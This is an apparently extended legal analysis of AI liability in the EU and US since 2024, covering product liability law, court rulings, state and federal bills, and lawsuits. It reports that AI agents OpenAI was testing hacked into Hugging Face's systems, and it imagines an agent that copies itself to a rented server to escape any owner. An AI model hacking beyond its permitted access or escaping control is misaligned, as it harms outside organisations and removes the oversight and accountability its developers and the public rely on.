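Frank's fourth argument closely matches the directive. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, which can include income lost through an injury. According to the recitals, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive.

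This matters for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear the losses. A customer whose agent sent money to the wrong account would have to seek compensation under contract law or another national rule, as would the executive delayed by Matthias's learning elevator.

### Developers, deployers and modified systems

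Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing out that another company built the underlying model. If that model was a defective component, its developer may be liable too, and the injured person can claim the whole amount from either company. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many AI developers are, its importer and authorised representative in the EU can also be liable.

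A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a system outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A hospital might meet this test by retraining a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. The hospital could avoid liability by proving that its changes had not affected the defective part.

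Retraining may lead to disputes about control. A modification is within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A developer that sells a retraining service has arguably consented to its customers' changes, but it might respond that it never approved a customer's particular use.

Most deployers do not modify systems this much. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. Using the program does not make her its manufacturer, and she remains liable for mistakes in the letters under existing national rules, which usually require proof of fault. The same applies to a hospital that uses a diagnostic program as supplied. The EU has therefore given a fairly clear answer to the question that Frank's word "owners" left open. Developers are strictly liable for defects, while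 most deployers are liable for their own carelessness.

### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive, and they are not equally ready. In Germany, the Bundestag's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) listed the final vote for 8 October. Januschewsky reports that parliament passed the law that day, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

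Missing the deadline matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so an Austrian patient might have to sue under the old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to its *AI liability directive*, an official history of the legislation. The European Commission's milder proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have kept national fault rules and made them easier for claimants to use.

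As EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* shows, the proposal's two main parts covered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by any AI system. The claimant would still have had to prove the defendant's fault, but the court could then have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output if the connection was reasonably likely.

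Suppose a hospital fails to recalibrate a diagnostic program as its instructions require, and the program misses a patient's illness. Under the withdrawn directive, the patient would have had to prove that the hospital was at fault and that the missed diagnosis caused the injury. The court could have presumed that the failure to recalibrate caused the missed diagnosis. The hospital could have rebutted that presumption by showing that a properly calibrated program made the same mistake.

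The proposal covered deployers as well as developers. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the examples of a delivery company whose drone operator ignores the instructions and a company that misuses AI recruitment software. A rejected job applicant may have suffered discrimination or lost income without physical injury, so the product liability rules would not help the applicant.

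The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. It suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal was already in trouble. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

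Claims against deployers therefore depend on 27 national systems, without shared rules on disclosure or causation. The product liability presumptions do not help a patient who complains that a hospital misused a sound program. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, a study that Parliament published in July 2025 found both directives insufficient and went further than the abandoned proposal, calling for a separate strict liability regime for high-risk AI.

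### The dispute over reviving it

Parliament took up AI liability again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal a "big mistake", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be liable for harm, just as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, had made a narrower argument in an interview shortly before. According to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, he argued that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

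Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that national governments had been very reluctant to proceed and that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some of the same issues. The split did not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the proposal, had earlier joined Benifei in asking the Commission to revive it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

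Kokalari's reply does not answer Benifei's point, because the AI Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation. But van Sparrentak's comparison is a weak argument for reviving the abandoned 2022 proposal. The 2024 directive already makes developers strictly liable when defective software injures someone, as it does for phone chargers. The 2022 proposal would have required proof of fault.

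Van Sparrentak also wanted a new law to cover testing and development, where the gap is wider. Under Article 11, a manufacturer avoids liability if it can show that it had neither released the product to the market nor brought it into service. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) links the renewed calls for legislation to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents reached outside organisations' systems during testing. An organisation harmed in this way could not claim under the directive even if the product were already on sale, because only natural persons can. The 2022 proposal might have helped the organisation establish causation, but only after it had proved that the developer was at fault.

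## US courts and proposals since 2024

Unlike the EU directive, US federal law does not classify software as a product, so judges decide the question case by case. For decades, most treated software as a service. Segura and Lanphear, two lawyers who defend companies against product liability claims, found in July 2025 that courts were growing more willing to treat it as a product.

### How courts decide whether software is a product

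In 2023 a federal court in California considered lawsuits accusing social media companies of designing their platforms to addict children. The companies argued that a platform is a service. The judge asked whether each allegedly defective function resembled something in a physical product, rather than classifying whole platforms. She found a physical counterpart for every function she examined this way, so the design claims could proceed. A 2024 ruling used a similar method for safety features in Uber's app and found some of them sufficiently like products.

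A federal court in Florida took a broader view that year, treating the whole dating app Grindr as a product because the company had designed it, marketed it to a mass audience and made money from it.

In May 2025, a court in the same Florida district issued the best-known ruling on AI. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI, the company's app for talking to chatbots often modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. The court let Garcia bring product claims over the app's design features, such as inadequate age checks, but not over the ideas or expression in the chatbots' replies. It also let her pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

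A New York court made a similar distinction in June 2025, in a case about social media algorithms that had allegedly targeted a child with harmful content. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act often protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but the court held that this protection did not automatically cover how a company had built its recommendation system.

Uber made a different argument in Ohio, that its app was not a product but that the state's Product Liability Act had nevertheless abolished negligence claims over the app's design. If Uber is right, an injured person might have neither a product liability claim nor a negligence claim over the design. A federal judge referred the question to the Ohio Supreme Court in July 2025.

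These rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claim. Character.AI settled Garcia's case and four others in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Frank's test depended on how closely the supplier had worked with the customer. The Grindr ruling comes closest to it, since the court treated the app as a product partly because it was mass-marketed. But the court wanted the cost of an injury to fall on whoever could best prevent it, while Frank emphasised the seller's ability to spread the cost among buyers.

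The Garcia ruling could lead to different results from Frank's test. Frank would have applied strict liability to a mass-market version of Mortimer's home diagnostic program, which recommends an antihistamine without asking about asthma. Under the Garcia approach, the patient would describe the missing question as a design flaw, and the developer would describe the recommendation as content. Both descriptions are accurate because a chatbot's design determines what it writes. The ruling doesn't make clear which should prevail.

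### Consumers as claimants, and a bankrupt developer

Contrary to Frank's forecast, developers now supply AI programs directly to consumers. Garcia's son used Character.AI without a professional intermediary. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by November 2026, alleging among other things that it gave dangerous medical advice. A developer sued by a consumer cannot blame a physician's judgment, but it may still blame the user's conduct, and American courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause.

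Winning such a case does little for a plaintiff if the developer cannot pay. In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts the company's assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Disney had agreed to buy some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

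Character.AI blamed its Chapter 11 filing on its high costs, together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

In a bankruptcy, people with unpaid injury claims usually rank behind lenders who hold collateral. Suppose $30 million remains after those lenders are paid, and the other creditors are owed $90 million. Each of those other creditors receives a third of their claim, so a family owed $3 million gets $1 million.

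Frank assumed that somebody able to pay would stand behind the machine. That assumption is safe for Google but not for a start-up with a popular app and little cash. His argument about spreading losses has the same weakness, because a developer can pass a loss on to buyers only while it still has buyers. Insurance or a solvent co-defendant, such as a component supplier, could cover the damages. Strict liability alone would not, because it makes a claim easier to win but does not give the defendant the money to pay it.

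### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or selling a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Deployers would face the same liability if they substantially modified a system or intentionally used it contrary to its intended purpose.

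The rule on substantial modification resembles the EU directive's. A hospital that used a diagnostic program as supplied would usually be liable only for its own negligence under state law. The bill had not become law by 30 September 2026, when Hawley argued at a Senate hearing that AI developers should face product liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

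California has gone further than Congress by barring one defence to AI liability claims. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

AB 316 rules out the simplest version of Karnow's argument, in which the machine's own decision relieves every human of liability. It does not create strict liability. A claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and a defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. A developer could not argue "the agent did it, so we are not liable", but could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this type of harm. The law takes the same defence away from developers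 and deployers, so it does not divide liability between them.

### The Hugging Face breach

The first prominent test of AB 316 arose from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, noted that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and counted at least four breaches in all. The agents obtained confidential information, but the data known by late July to have been compromised were answers to a test of hacking skill, which Porcaro described as "fairly benign". The reported harm did not include physical injury.

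Hugging Face was the obvious claimant, but it had not sued by early October. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, seeking no damages. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group asked for an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation. LASST relied on the state's computer crime and unfair competition laws and argued that OpenAI was "responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

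LASST must show two things that AB 316 does not establish. The first is that LASST itself was injured, and it cites dozens of hours that its staff diverted to briefing officials and the public. The second is that OpenAI acted knowingly. AB 316 stops OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, but does not attribute an agent's knowledge to the company. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it.

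California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, making it a "public nuisance". He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any resulting profits. A public nuisance claim concerns danger to the community, so the state can sue without being the party whose systems the agents entered. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

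OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the case reveals little about how courts would divide liability if a customer had been running them. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez is more concerned about a future agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, leaving no owner to sue. AB 316 would not help there, since a claimant would first have to find someone who had developed, modified or used the agent.

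### The response in Washington

The Trump administration favours lawsuits over new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

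Existing law may not support this approach. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

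Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. This put Hawley at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes. The bill would amend the federal hacking law to add criminal and civil liability. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, sets out how it would treat the two groups:

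- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards.

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to monitor prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server. The retailer is not liable under the bill because it had no idea the agent might do this. The developer is liable if its safeguards were poor. If they were reasonable, neither the developer nor the retailer is liable under the bill, and the competitor bears the loss.

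The CLAIM Act, drafted by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would change that result. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Senate negotiators were also discussing a milder measure in September. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). The Hawley–Murphy bill had not become law by late November, when Lopez described it.

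### Should advanced AI count as abnormally dangerous?

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, thinks courts already have a suitable rule. American law imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes reasonable care. He argues that advanced AI fits because models are getting better at hacking and their safeguards will always be imperfect. A victim might then be able to collect the whole loss from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. Judges and juries would not have to work out from current research what a careful AI company would have done.

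Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this rule to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not data theft or financial loss. Frank's fourth argument relied on the same limit. Hugging Face would therefore have to persuade a court to extend the rule, unless a state legislature did so.

His example also weakens his case. Porcaro says that OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, which is a reason to call the company careless. The dynamite rule matters most when a blasting company has taken every sensible precaution and debris still breaks a neighbour's window. The AI equivalent would be a company that isolated and monitored its agents with the best available methods and still failed to contain them.

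Strict liability could also discourage open-source development, an objection Kahn (2026) raises in *Strict liability is gaining traction*. A developer that releases a model for public download usually cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and may have no sales over which to spread a loss. The effect depends on who is liable. Trahan's draft targets developers, whereas Porcaro's rule targets hosts and users and might spare a volunteer who only published the model. But a victim might then have a claim only against an anonymous user with no money.

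Kahn adds that strict liability might lead AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. If a developer must pay for a customer's mistakes anyway, it has a reason to offer the service itself so that it can control the risk and keep the revenue.

### Returning to the original product rule

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would keep strict product liability but change how courts define a defect. Under the most recent Restatement of product liability law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. An airbag that inflates as specified has no such defect, even if the passenger is hurt. But the developer of a self-driving car may write its safety goal as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended, however good the system is. Geistfeld argues that this penalises developers for adopting ambitious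 safety goals.

He would return to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A of the previous Restatement, the source of modern strict product liability. A court would ask whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers expected, given any adequate warning. If a cancer-screening program came with a clear warning of how often it missed tumours, one missed tumour would not prove a defect. A patient would have a much stronger claim if the program missed far more tumours on images from a common scanner that the warning did not mention. This approach fits Frank's view that a wrong answer is not itself a defect.

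The main objection is that consumers may have no settled expectations about a new technology, so companies could shape them through warnings. A chatbot developer might warn that its product can be wrong about anything, then argue that consumers should not have expected it to be more reliable. Geistfeld's requirement that warnings be adequate offers some protection, but courts would have to decide how specific a warning must be.

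The rule also offers little help to Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing an internal model, not selling a product, and Hugging Face was not its customer. The rule fits cases like Garcia's much better, because a family would not expect an entertainment app to encourage a child to harm himself.

### Expanding negligence

Lawmakers could instead keep negligence and define the duties developers owe to outsiders, as the Hawley–Murphy bill would do for hacking. The allegations against OpenAI fit negligence well. LASST claims that the company ran its hacking tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk activity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says other labs face the same challenge, but that would not be a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs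 lacked working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them.

Ordinary negligence law also restricts claims for pure economic loss, so an expanded rule would have to cover the cost of a data breach explicitly. Proof is a harder problem. LASST could draw on detailed reports published by OpenAI and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but a victim of a more secretive company's agent might know only that an agent had entered its network. Even with full disclosure, a victim would recover nothing if the developer had taken reasonable care.

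That limit also makes negligence easier on open-source developers, since a volunteer who takes sensible precautions is not liable for every later misuse. But it is hard to decide which precautions are sensible when users can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such models were more likely to have the opposite effect. If courts decided that removable safeguards were never reasonable, negligence could restrict open-source development almost as much as strict liability.

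In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that negligence, product liability and strict liability should each govern different uses of AI or different kinds of harm, with legislation where necessary. They also think courts can often decide cases without knowing how a system reached its decision, by asking whether the defendant behaved reasonably or whether a better design was available. Under their approach, product liability could apply to a companion app and negligence to a laboratory test. But companies now sell the same general-purpose model for medical questions, programming and unsupervised work online, so the parties would often have to argue about which rule applied before they could argue about fault or defect.
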